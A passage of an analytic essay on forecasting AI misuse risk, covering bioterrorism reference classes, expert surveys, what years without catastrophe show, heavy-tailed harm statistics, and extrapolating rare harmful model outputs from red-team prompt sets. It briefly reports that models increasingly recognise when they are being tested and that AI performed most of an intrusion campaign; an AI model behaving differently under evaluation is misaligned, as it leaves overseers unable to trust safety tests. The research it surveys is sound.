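A forecaster estimating how likely an individual is to carry out a biological attack next year has to decide which past cases to count, and different choices give very different answers. This is the reference class problem. Downes and Hobbs quote the risk researchers Aven, Renn and Rosa on choosing a comparison population: "There is no objective approach for making this mental construction."

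The broadest candidate for a comparison class is all terrorism. One database contains about 30,000 terrorist acts from 1968 to 2006, of which about 11,000 injured or killed someone. With so many cases, a forecaster can measure how often attacks hurt anybody (37% of the time) with almost no error from chance. The class is also a reminder that people who want to cause harm usually choose simpler weapons than microbes. But the forecaster still needs another source for the share of attacks that were biological.

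Past biological plots are a closer comparison. *Introduction to Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Balicer and Wiser, 2007) reports a search of the largest unclassified database of incidents in which criminals or terrorists used biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological agents. The database contained 383 incidents between 1900 and 2001. In 77 of them, somebody deliberately used a biological agent to harm people, and only four of those that occurred after 1945 caused more than ten casualties.

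Combining the two classes doesn't improve the estimate. Thirty thousand acts in 39 years is 769 a year. Multiplying that by the biological share (77 ÷ 30,000) and then by the share with more than ten casualties (4 ÷ 77) gives four events divided by 39 years. The 30,000 cases cancel out, so the estimate depends on only those four events. Over the correct period for them, 1946 to 2001, the rate is 0.07 a year, or one every 14 years. With so few events, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.18 a year.

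The biological class accurately reflects how often people fail or choose crude methods. Of the 167 incidents in a separate tally in Balicer and Wiser's chapter, two were aerosol releases, 22 were food contaminations (20 of them by criminals), and 102 had no means of dissemination listed. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax but failed, possibly because it had picked a harmless strain. But the class mixes organised groups with lone poisoners, and it ends in 2001, long before people could ask AI models for help with decisions such as choosing a strain.

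Lone attackers with scientific training are the class that best fits the question, but it contains hardly any cases. The best known is the anthrax letters of 2001, which the FBI eventually blamed on Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at a US Army laboratory who died before he could be tried. Balicer and Wiser think no known method could have predicted either the attacker or the targets. With so few cases, a forecaster who uses this class has to get the rate from elsewhere. Righetti, for example, draws partly on cases from other fields and assumes that each year 0.3 per million capable laboratory biologists with a PhD would try to make a virus, compared with 0.03 per million capable people with only a science or engineering degree.

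A big advantage of counting exposure in people is that the estimate can grow as AI makes more people capable. But the comparison class consists of people with training, and AI might replace training. The people AI would add have never had the capability, so nobody has observed how often they would try to use it.

### How well did the experts do?

A forecaster can ask experts instead of counting past cases. The best-known attempt is *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005). Richard Lugar, then chair of the US Senate's foreign relations committee, asked security experts how likely four kinds of attack were within five and ten years. A later study of the survey, Johns Hopkins APL's *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024), reproduces the average ten-year estimates, which were 29.2% for a nuclear attack, 40% for a radiological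 one, 32.6% for a biological one and 30.5% for a chemical one.

By 2015 there had been no nuclear or radiological attack and no major biological one. The chemical forecast is harder to score because accounts of the survey differ on where an attack had to occur. In August 2013, during Syria's civil war, sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The Acronym Institute's *29% probability of nuclear attack in the next ten years* (2005) says the survey covered attacks "somewhere in the world", so Ghouta should count. A later paper quoted by Johns Hopkins APL gives the same percentages as the probability of an attack on the United States, which would exclude Ghouta.

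The three misses are weaker evidence against the experts than they look. If the risks were independent, the experts' average estimates implied a 29% chance that none of the three attacks would happen (0.708 × 0.6 × 0.674), and a higher chance if the risks tend to rise and fall together. The average five-year estimate for a radiological attack was 27.1%, so even on the experts' own figures no such attack was the more likely outcome, although Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog, joked four years after the survey that 2010 would have to be a gruesome year for the five-year estimates to hold up. It would take many forecasts of this kind, rather than one decade's results, to show whether the experts were too pessimistic.

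A survey from the following year was less accurate. HeraldNet's *Most experts in poll expect another 9/11 within 5 years* (2006) reports that 84% of 116 foreign policy experts thought an attack on the scale of September 11 was likely in the United States within five years. None occurred. "Likely" presumably means more than even odds, so most of the group leaned toward the wrong outcome. However, the experts had all lived through the same few years and read the same news, so the 97 who answered "likely" made something closer to one shared mistake than 97 separate ones.

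In *Terror predictions* (2012), the political scientist John Mueller collects many more alarming forecasts. He includes Richard Clarke's recollection that President Clinton had put the chance of a chemical or biological attack in the United States within ten years at 100%. The anthrax letters technically fulfilled that forecast, though Clinton probably meant a larger attack. Collections of striking predictions have the same weakness as collections of striking misuse cases, because both leave out the unremarkable ones.

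A base rate would not obviously have beaten Lugar's experts. In 2005, a forecaster who used the four postwar biological attacks would have put the chance of another within ten years at about 51%, well above the experts' 32.6%. The estimate is higher largely because it is based on attacks with more than ten casualties, a threshold far below that of a mass-casualty attack. A forecaster who overlooked that would have been even more alarmed than the experts.

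### Can anyone put a number on nuclear terrorism?

Estimates of the yearly chance of a nuclear terrorist attack range from one in three billion (Mueller) to more than one in two (the political scientist Graham Allison). Downes and Hobbs point out that the two differ by nine orders of magnitude.

Part of the explanation is that many of these models break an attack into steps and multiply the chances of success. If a plot has 20 steps and each has a one-in-three chance, it succeeds about once in 3.5 billion attempts. With a one-in-two chance at each step it succeeds about once in a million, and with 90% it succeeds 12% of the time. Analysts who disagree moderately about every step can therefore reach very different totals, and there are hardly any past cases to check them against. Matthew Bunn, whose model is one of the most influential, put the yearly chance that a group would try to buy nuclear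 material on the black market at about 30%, and its chance of success at 20%. He based this on two groups, Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, which had both tried and failed.

Downes and Hobbs conclude that nuclear terrorism is a "virtual risk", meaning that the available data are too far removed from the event for any analyst to give it a meaningful probability. They think the published estimates are misleading because they look scientific and influence governments. They would keep the models, but use them to find out where experts disagree and what to research next.

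Righetti argues for giving numbers anyway because they show how uncertain people are and which premises they disagree about. That is close to what Downes and Hobbs want from models. The dispute is over whether the final figure should influence decisions, and it's hard to see how a decision-maker could do without one. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and would prevent an epidemic that would cost $100 billion. It is worth buying if the yearly chance of the epidemic is above one in 10,000. A government that declines to estimate that chance still has to decide whether to buy the safeguard, and either choice implies a view about whether the chance is above that threshold.

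A wide range of estimates can still guide a decision if the whole range falls on one side of the relevant threshold. Righetti's baseline for an epidemic started by a lone attacker runs from 0.02% to 1.4% a year, a seventyfold spread, but all of it is above one in 10,000. This is still one author's range, and the truth could be outside it. The nuclear estimates fall on both sides of any threshold a government might care about, so Downes and Hobbs are right that those numbers can't guide a decision. It is more useful there to find out which steps Mueller and Allison disagree about.

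### When a base rate carries over

The company with three bans per million users can expect 900 bans from 300 million users only if the actors, tools, defences and record-keeping all stay roughly the same.

Better detection alone would raise the count above 900. If the extra 100 million users come from a new region or through resellers, the actors may also change, and nobody knows whether the new users misuse the model as often as existing users do.

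New defences can make one base rate too high and another too low. Downes and Hobbs cite research on airport metal detectors, which reduced hijackings. Terrorists turned to hostage-taking and assassination attempts instead, and about as many civilians died. A forecaster who had applied the old rates would have expected too many hijackings and too few of the other attacks.

A forecast of next quarter's romance scams on an unchanged model may well meet all four conditions, but a forecast for a stronger model can't, because the tools have changed. The old base rate is then an estimate of how much misuse there would be if the new model made no difference, and the forecaster needs separate evidence to decide how far to adjust it.

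## What the absence of a catastrophe so far shows

For the worst harms, the record of AI misuse contains no events at all. ChatGPT has been public for four years, and nobody has traced a deliberate epidemic, or anything on that scale, to the misuse of a general-purpose AI model. Many people find this reassuring, for roughly the following reasons:

1. Capable AI models have been widely available for years.
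2. Some people want to cause mass harm.
3. If the models gave these people much help, one of them would have caused a catastrophe by now.
4. Nobody has.
5. So the risk is low.

Step 4 is fairly secure because, although companies miss a lot of small-scale misuse, a deliberate epidemic would be hard to overlook. Steps 1 to 3 are weaker. Even if they all held, they would show only that the models released so far give little help, but the conclusion also covers models that nobody has used yet.

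### What four quiet years can rule out

Suppose that catastrophes happen at random, at an average rate of r per year. The chance of seeing none in n years is then e^(−rn). The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = ln(20) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

Medical researchers use the same rule when nobody in a drug trial has had a particular side effect. After four years without a catastrophe, the upper bound is 0.75 catastrophes a year, which corresponds to a 53% chance of at least one in any given year. Hardly anybody thinks the risk is that high, but they base this on other evidence, such as how rare biological attacks were before AI. Lowering the bound to 1% a year would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

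The record can also help a forecaster choose between rival estimates, if it would be much more likely under one than under another.

| Yearly chance of a catastrophe | Chance of four quiet years | How much likelier four quiet years are at 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 98.8% | – |
| 0.9% | 96.4% | 1.02 times |
| 1.5% | 94.1% | 1.05 times |
| 10% | 65.6% | 1.5 times |
| 50% | 6.3% | 16 times |

Four years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence for choosing between the biosecurity experts' two median forecasts of yearly risk, the 0.3% baseline and the 1.5% for AI that matches top virologists. Someone who began by thinking them equally likely would now favour the lower one by 51 to 49, and would need 57 such years to favour it by two to one. The four years are, however, strong evidence against a 2022 forecast that put the yearly risk at 50%.

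Step 3 fails because of the same arithmetic. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that, by the company's own measurements, models in mid-2025 may have doubled or tripled the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. Suppose he is right, and AI tripled the yearly risk of a catastrophe from 0.3% to 0.9%. The chance of four years without one would still be 96%, so AI could be giving attackers a lot of help even though no catastrophe has happened.

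Failed attempts would be more informative than the absence of disasters. If ten groups a year tried to start an epidemic and each had a 2% chance of success, there would still be a 45% chance that all 40 attempts over four years failed. A government that knew about those attempts would not call the risk low. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Steph Batalis of Georgetown University contrasts the huge sample of successful and failed cyberattacks with the handful of biological ones. With so few cases, she says, it's hard to tell whether lack of knowledge or something else stops people.

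### When a missing surge is strong evidence

The same argument works much better for common harms. Suppose police record 100,000 cases of a certain fraud in a normal year, and the total usually moves by about 5% for reasons unrelated to AI. A forecaster predicts that a new model will raise it by 50%. A year later the total is 101,000. The predicted rise was ten times the normal movement, so unless reporting collapsed at the same time, the forecast was wrong for that year. If the forecaster had predicted a rise of only 5%, the total couldn't have shown whether the forecast was right, because it usually moves by about that much anyway.

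A flat total shows that the model's effect was small but not why, and the reason determines whether it will stay small. Lukošiūtė and Swanda list four reasons attackers adopt a technology: it cuts their costs, lets them reach more victims, needs little expertise, or helps them evade defences. AI-written phishing seemed to offer all four, yet observed criminal use stayed low. One explanation they consider comes from the researcher Cormac Herley, who argues that scammers deliberately make their emails suspicious so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, studies of whether AI could write convincing emails measured an ability that scammers didn't want.

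Lukošiūtė and Swanda also describe an earlier threat that did not materialize. Since 2013, researchers have written thousands of papers on adversarial examples, which are images subtly altered to make an AI system misread them. The paper that started the field has more than 18,000 citations. Yet they found a striking absence of documented cases in which attackers had used the mathematical technique to cause harm. People who want to fool a camera tend to use simpler methods, such as wearing a mask. More than a decade without such cases, even though anyone could read the instructions, is decent evidence that attackers had little use for the technique. It is weaker evidence about the future, because vision models are gaining more control over physical machines.

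### Predictions that came too early

Other predicted waves of misuse also came later or were smaller than people feared. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it worried that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released the full version that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The sceptics were right about GPT-2, but by 2026 a single app studio was using Claude to run thousands of fake dating personas, so the worry about mass-produced deception was reasonable for later models.

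The sceptics were more accurate about the 2024 elections. Some voters encountered deepfakes, including a phone call imitating President Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary, but the flood many people had predicted did not come. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still described AI manipulation as documented but not widespread, even though in experiments AI-written content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human-written content. The hard part of political manipulation may be getting people's attention, and better text doesn't help much with that.

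Cybercrime has changed the most. In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* (autumn 2025), John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI argued from the base rate of damage. NotPetya, possibly the costliest cyberattack in history, did $10 billion of damage, and most very large attacks cost hundreds of millions. The security expert Bruce Schneier said he wasn't worried, and that the results of early attempts to have AI break into a network by itself "aren't great". In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign, in which AI did 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, according to Bengio and colleagues.

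In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with much stronger hacking skills. Later that month, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) wrote in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* that there might be "a few years of constant hacks" before things settled down. Schneier had already called the transition period "kind of scary" the previous autumn, and said that defenders would benefit more in the long run. But the new model clearly made the transition seem more serious to him, and he changed his emphasis despite a long record without an AI-driven disaster.

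Even the evidence on phishing has changed. Bengio and colleagues cite a sharp increase in phishing and similar attacks in 2024, and judge that AI very likely contributed to the growth of phishing and deepfakes. They think its contribution to data theft was limited, and they leave open whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of cyberattacks, because better detection could also explain a rise. According to VulnCheck, attackers exploited more software flaws per day in 2026 than in 2025. None of this refutes Halstead's point about the size of losses. But anyone who had predicted every year from 2019 that AI-driven cybercrime would not arrive that year would have looked right for a long time, and their record would not have helped them judge when to stop making that prediction.

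### A case for calm that doesn't rest on quiet years

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give other reasons for doubting that AI misuse calls for drastic measures. They describe AI as "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. They argue that a request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is a marketer or a scammer, so training models to refuse will never be the main defence. Email filters, secure browsers and software fixes work whoever wrote the message. Defenders can also use AI, and can often find flaws in their own systems before attackers do.

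Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biology. They accept that the danger of bioweapons is real and that terrorists will probably find some use for AI, as they have for the internet. But they say existing defences, such as restricting access to dangerous materials, will also work against attackers who use AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan base their argument about misuse on the balance between attackers and defenders. People often think they expect misuse to grow slowly because all new technology spreads slowly. In May 2026 they corrected this in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, explaining that slow adoption is their argument about jobs and that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change how it works. They also deny that anyone can give well-founded probabilities for AI risk, because there is no useful reference class. If they are right about that, step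 5 is unsupported too, since nobody could infer a low probability from four years without a catastrophe either.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on the defences existing and keeping up. In cybersecurity, the defenders' advantage was hard to see in late 2026. Schneier and Raghavan worry about old banking and airline systems that nobody will fix fast enough, even if defenders find every flaw first. In biology, Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 DNA suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu virus. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that this is a reason to make suppliers screen their orders, whatever happens with AI. Amodei wants mandatory screening too, but they disagree about whether AI companies should also have to restrict their models. The absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't help much with that question.

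### How long have dangerous models been available?

The four years since ChatGPT's release are too long a period for step 1, because early models could do far less than current ones. AI reached the virologist level specified in the experts' forecast only in spring 2025, with OpenAI's o3. If the higher forecast of 1.5% applies from then, attackers have had such help for only about 20 months by December 2026. Twenty months without a catastrophe are just 1.02 times as likely at 0.3% as at 1.5%. If a biological attack takes a year to prepare, one begun with o3's help could have occurred only in the last eight of those months.

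The record for the newest models is even shorter. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) describes a notable jump in hacking ability with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in February 2026, then significant further advances with Mythos Preview on 7 April. Anthropic at first gave only a few major technology companies access to Mythos, so most threat actors couldn't have misused it.

For models up to mid-2025, a trial by the non-profit Active Site provides more direct evidence than the lack of disasters. Active Site asked 153 novices to attempt five laboratory tasks, some with a leading AI model and others with only the internet. According to Transformer, 5–7% of each group completed the three core tasks, and the models gave no significant help. This is good evidence against a large effect on beginners' laboratory work. However, most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried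 more about people who already have skills, and the trial couldn't test models released later.

The absence of a catastrophe may also be partly due to safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra protections because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. Amodei says that since mid-2025 Anthropic has run a classifier that blocks answers related to bioweapons, and that such classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. Suppose that five people a year would otherwise get useful help with an attack, and the safeguards stop four of them. The record would then reflect only one such person a year. Amodei fears that companies might drop their classifiers to save money, since nothing obliges them to keep them. In this example, five people a year would then get help.

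Safeguards can only partly explain the absence of a catastrophe so far. Anthropic had no such classifier before mid-2025, so the absence in earlier years must have had other causes, most likely weaker models and a shortage of willing attackers. Safeguards on open-weight models are also easier to remove. Someone who credits safeguards for every year without a disaster and treats any disaster as proof of danger holds a theory that no record could contradict. A company could support the claim that its safeguards prevented a catastrophe by showing whom they stopped. Anthropic's five published biological cases don't show this, because the company did not claim that any of the scientists involved meant to cause harm.

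### Motive without ability

Step 2 is true, but it leaves out that few people who want to cause mass harm are able to. Amodei thinks ability and motive may be negatively correlated. A person who can make and release a dangerous virus probably has years of training in biology, a career, self-discipline and a lot to lose. Exceptions such as Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who sent bombs by post and evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, are famous partly because they are unusual. Amodei fears that AI could break this correlation by guiding an angry person of average ability through the whole process, as technical support helps someone fix a computer.

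A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 50,000 people can make such a virus today, and each has a one in ten million chance per year of wanting to release it. On average, one person would want to every 200 years. Now suppose AI gives the same ability to five million others, who haven't been through the long training that filters out most violent people, and each has a one in a million chance per year. Then about five people a year would want to release it. The absence of attacks in the first situation would be almost useless for predicting the second.

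The result depends on the assumption that the newcomers are more dangerous, person for person, than the experts. Righetti's forecast assumes the opposite, with less trained people a tenth as likely to attempt an attack as biologists with a PhD. In the example, that would mean one new attacker every 20 years, a hundredth as many as in Amodei's version. Nobody has good data to show which assumption is closer to the truth.

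American universities award nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and related fields every year, yet the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. Transformer presents this as reassuring because it shows that skill seldom leads to violence. But Amodei would also expect biologists to attack rarely, and his worry is about people who aren't biologists.

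Amodei thinks the best objection is that violent people might not release a virus even if they could make one. They could easily catch the disease themselves, many have military-style fantasies that a virus doesn't satisfy, and most would lack the patience for months of laboratory work. Amodei finds this plausible but considers it weak protection, because motives change and ideological terrorists, such as the September 11 hijackers, can be very patient. He thinks an attack probably won't happen as soon as one becomes widely possible, but across millions of people and a few years, he sees a serious risk of one that could kill millions.

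Amodei's argument therefore predicts a quiet period, which makes it hard to test, because a few more years without an attack would fit his view and the sceptics' view about equally well. He is also mainly worried about models stronger than those he had when he wrote. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which previewed the essay, reports that he believes AI could amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two. To check his claims sooner, researchers would have to measure the steps that come before an attack, such as whether untrained people with AI can complete the laboratory work and whether more of them start to ask for help with it.

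### Acting early or waiting

Governments have to choose safeguards before they have conclusive evidence. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma, because a government that acts too early may lock in measures that don't work, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. Zvi adds in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a reply to Amodei, that people relax further each time nothing happens and find out only afterwards that they relaxed too much.

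The dilemma is much milder for common harms. A government that waits a year to see whether AI increases fraud will probably learn the answer, though any extra fraud will continue in the meantime. If it waits a year to see whether AI increases the risk of a deliberate epidemic, it will learn almost nothing unless one happens. It would take many years without an epidemic to provide real evidence, and by then the models would be very different.

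*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that early studies of global warming and the ozone layer predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and warns that waiting for "enough" evidence could prevent governments from acting when they need to. The comparison is imperfect because those scientists could work from physics and chemistry, while a forecaster of misuse has to guess what people will do. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes justified, but they want stronger reasons for it when a measure restricts companies that have harmed nobody, or when a government could strengthen society's defences instead.

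Both sides support measures that produce better evidence, such as incident reporting and more openness from AI companies. Amodei would start with transparency laws and add stricter rules as the risks become clearer, though he thinks it may soon be time for specific rules on bioweapons. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes two ways to act before a disaster. Companies can commit in advance to adopt specific protections if new evidence of risk appears, or governments can require evidence of safety before a release. Both depend on tests that detect the danger in time, but Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to recognise when someone is testing them.

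## Rare, extreme harms that small samples miss

AI misuse hasn't caused a catastrophe so far, but it has caused many smaller harms, such as scams and break-ins. A forecaster can try to use these to estimate how likely much larger harms are, as insurers and seismologists do with floods and earthquakes. This works only if the forecaster knows how quickly events become rarer as they get worse, and if large events come about in much the same way as small ones.

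A tail event is a rare event far more severe than the typical case. A distribution of harm has a heavy tail if a few extreme events can account for much of the total. Deaths from terrorism are an example. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) analysed 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. The deadliest, the attack on New York on September 11, 2001, killed 2,749 people, more than five times as many as the next deadliest.

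### Why a sample's average is usually too low

Suppose that 9,999 of every 10,000 AI-enabled frauds cost $10,000 each, and the remaining one costs $1 billion. The expected loss per fraud is about $110,000, and over 90% of it comes from the one huge case. A researcher with records of 1,000 frauds has a 90% chance of having no huge case among them. The average loss in those records would be $10,000, which is 11 times too low. If the records do include a huge case, the average is at least $1 million, which is at least nine times too high.

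These errors would cancel out over many samples, but the researcher has only one, and its average is probably too low. The researcher would need about 30,000 records to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the billion-dollar frauds.

Real harms come in more than two sizes, and the usual model for a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, also called a power law. If m is the smallest event that counts, then

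chance that an event is larger than x = (m ÷ x)^α

A lower exponent α means a heavier tail. Events ten times as large are 100 times as rare when α is 2, but only 16 times as rare when α is 1.2.

The largest of n events is typically around the size that one event in n exceeds:

typical largest event = m × n^(1/α)

For 1,000 events and an exponent of 1.2, this is 1,000^(1/1.2), or about 316 times the minimum. The share of all expected harm that comes from events above any size x is

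share beyond x = (m ÷ x)^(α − 1)

At 316 times the minimum, the share is 316^(−0.2), or about 32%. So nearly a third of the expected harm comes from events worse than the worst one a forecaster with 1,000 records would typically have seen. With an exponent of 2, that share is about 3%.

| Exponent | Average harm (multiples of the minimum) | Typical largest of 1,000 events | Share of expected harm beyond it |
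|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11 | 534 | 53% |
| 1.2 | 6 | 316 | 32% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 100 | 10% |
| 2 | 2 | 32 | 3% |

The largest event also varies a lot from sample to sample. With an exponent of 1.2, about 37% of samples contain nothing above 316 times the minimum, while about 6% contain an event above 3,160 times the minimum. The sample average is below the true average in roughly five samples out of six. More records help only slowly, and the forecaster would need a billion of them to bring the share of harm beyond the typical largest event down from 32% to 3%.

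### How hard the exponent is to estimate

The table makes the exponent look like something a forecaster can look up. In practice it has to come from the records, and the standard estimate is

α = n ÷ (sum of ln(x ÷ m) over all n events), with a standard error of α ÷ √n

If all 1,000 events follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.2, the estimated exponent will usually fall between 1.13 and 1.27. This range is narrow, but the average harm is 8.9 times the minimum at the low end and 4.6 times at the high end.

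Usually only the largest events follow the pattern, so the forecaster also has to decide where the tail begins. If the tail contains just 50 of the 1,000 events, the range for the exponent widens to 0.87–1.53. At 1.53, the average event in the tail does about three times as much harm as the smallest one there. At any exponent of 1 or less, the formula gives an infinite average. Real harm can't be infinite, so the pattern must break down at some size, but the records don't show where. The forecaster could start the tail lower down to get more data, but might then include ordinary events that follow a different pattern.

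Selection effects can change the exponent too. Suppose the chance that a victim reports a fraud doubles each time the loss grows tenfold. The exponent in the records would then be about 0.3 lower than the true one. A true exponent of 1.5 would appear as 1.2, and the forecaster would overestimate the danger from the largest frauds.

### Extrapolating from terrorism records

Terrorism is the deliberate harm for which researchers have tried hardest to extrapolate from small events to large ones. JASON's *Rare Events* (2009), written for the US Department of Defense by a group of scientists who advise the government, works through a simple version. The group took a power law that Clauset and two co-authors had earlier fitted to attacks between 1968 and 2006. On this curve, about one deadly attack in 10,000 kills at least 1,100 people. The exponent is 1.38, so attacks at least ten times as deadly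 are about 24 times as rare. (JASON's text gives 240 times, which is the ratio for attacks of exactly those sizes.)

The curve implies that a deadly attack has about a one in 35,000 chance of killing at least 2,749 people. The database contained 9,101 deadly attacks, so the expected number of attacks that deadly was 9,101 × 0.0000282, or 0.257. The chance of at least one was 1 − e^(−0.257), or about 23%. JASON assumed 2,400 deadly attacks over the next ten years and got a chance of about 7%.

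JASON then criticized its own forecast, noting that the number of attacks a year is unlikely to stay constant and that the single curve must be a mixture of different curves for different weapons. Mixing the curves does little harm as long as every weapon has already appeared in the data. But terrorists have never used a nuclear weapon, so nuclear attacks could be much more likely than the curve suggests without any sign of it in the data. JASON concluded that nobody should rely on a model without validating it, which is impossible for a model of events that haven't happened.

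Clauset and Woodard paid more attention to the uncertainty. They removed the September 11 attack from their data, resampled the remaining attacks 10,000 times, fitted a tail to each sample, and used each fit to calculate the probability of an attack as large as September 11. They also tried two alternatives to the power law, both of which fall faster at very large sizes.

| Tail model | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
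|---|---|---|
| Power law, tail starts at 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, start of tail estimated each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

All of these curves fit the data about equally well, but their estimates differ threefold. Data on more than 13,000 attacks were not enough to choose between them. Still, even the lowest interval starts at 6%, which supports Clauset and Woodard's main conclusion that the size of the attack was not a statistical fluke. Under the fitted power law, if about 1,000 of the attacks killed at least ten people, roughly 14% of the expected deaths from such attacks would come from ones larger than the typical largest attack in a sample of that size.

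Forecasts for 2012 to 2021 varied much more, because they depended on how many attacks there would be. The yearly number of deadly attacks had risen from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, mostly because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The three types of curve gave a 4–12% chance of an attack on the scale of September 11 if there were 400 deadly attacks a year, 19–46% if there were 2,000, and 64–94% if there were 10,000. JASON's curve is nearly the same as the power law, but JASON's forecast was 7% rather than 46%, mostly because it assumed 240 attacks a year instead of 2,000.

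Clauset and Woodard treat attacks as independent draws from a single, unchanging worldwide process, which they acknowledge is unlikely to hold in the long run. They also leave out new prevention efforts, since their data reflect only the efforts governments had already made.

One of several replies in the journal, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (Cui, Rohe and Zhang, 2013), tested the method on simulated data where the true value was known. A 90% interval should contain the true value nine times out of ten. The method's intervals did so about that often or more in four of the six set-ups, but only 64% and 71% of the time in the other two. The intervals in the table could therefore be too narrow, even if nothing about terrorism had changed.

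White (2013), in a reply with the same title, doubts that history is a good guide to rare human acts. Nobody had assassinated a US president by 1864, so a forecaster using the record would have expected no assassinations over the next 40 years, but there were three. In 1902, a forecaster using the previous 40 years would have expected about five during the 20th century, but there was one. White admits that the example is hardly definitive, and with so few events, some of the variation is chance.

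### A tail that changed over time

Mohtadi and Murshid (2009), in *The risk of catastrophic terrorism*, collected data on about 25,600 incidents between 1968 and the start of 2006 and took the highest number of deaths on any single day in each half-year. They fitted a generalised extreme value distribution, which is designed for such maximums, and let its centre, spread and tail change over time instead of assuming that the process stays the same.

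The tail grew heavier in the late 1970s in several of Mohtadi and Murshid's models. They link this to the Iranian revolution and to the 1979 siege of the Grand Mosque in Mecca, which began an era of attacks with more than 100 deaths. Another 33 such attacks followed, five in the 1980s, 11 in the 1990s and 17 between 2000 and 2006. They argue that nobody could have foreseen an attack like September 11 forty years earlier, but that the trend had made one much less implausible by 2001. The evidence that the tail itself grew heavier is weaker without September 11, so this conclusion depends a lot on one event.

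Clauset and Woodard, by contrast, found that the power-law pattern persisted for 40 years, and they got a similar answer from data ending in 1998. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because when there are more attacks, the deadliest day of a half-year tends to be worse even if each attack is no more dangerous than before. An increase in attacks could therefore explain a larger spread, though not a heavier tail.

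Mohtadi and Murshid's estimates of the yearly chance of a day with at least 1,000 deaths range from 0 to 24%, depending on the model. Much of the variation comes from the shape of the tail. When they use the raw numbers of deaths, most of their models imply a Pareto exponent below 1, for which expected deaths are infinite. When they use the logarithms of those numbers, the models imply a maximum possible death toll. They think the truth is somewhere in between, which leaves a very wide range for setting an insurance premium.

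### Forecasting the worst prompt

AI companies have a similar problem when they test a model before release, because they may try thousands of prompts and users may later send billions. If one prompt in a hundred million gets the model to help with something it should refuse, a test with a million prompts will probably miss it, but a deployment with ten billion prompts will include about 100 such prompts.

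In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) adapted tail extrapolation to this problem. A model's answer to the same prompt can vary, so a prompt that it refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 will almost always look safe if testers try it once. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the probability p of a harmful answer to each prompt. They convert p to a risk score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities. On this scale, the highest score often rises by about the same amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of prompts in deployment.

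Here is how that might look with invented numbers:

| Number of prompts | Highest score | Chance that the worst prompt gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −2.5 | 0.0005% |
| 1,000 (measured) | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 6.6% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A Claude model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 of these prompts and compared them with the worst prompt in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits one curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because a company may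 rely on them to conclude that a model is safe to release.

Small risks add up across many prompts, so the worst prompt isn't the only one that matters. If each of 500,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one of them will.

The method did much worse on some prompts written by real users. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots. They based their risk score on the probability that a model's response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low, by factors of 5 to 246, for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. The error did not consistently grow or shrink with model size.

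Those factors are for tests with only 44 prompts, at the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest off. With a similar score and one of the same models, the forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts but slightly too high with 5,000. Most of the other scores Schwarzer and Niekum tried on WildChat, such as response length, also gave forecasts that were too high. A company therefore can't correct the method by always adding the same safety margin.

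### What the straight line assumes

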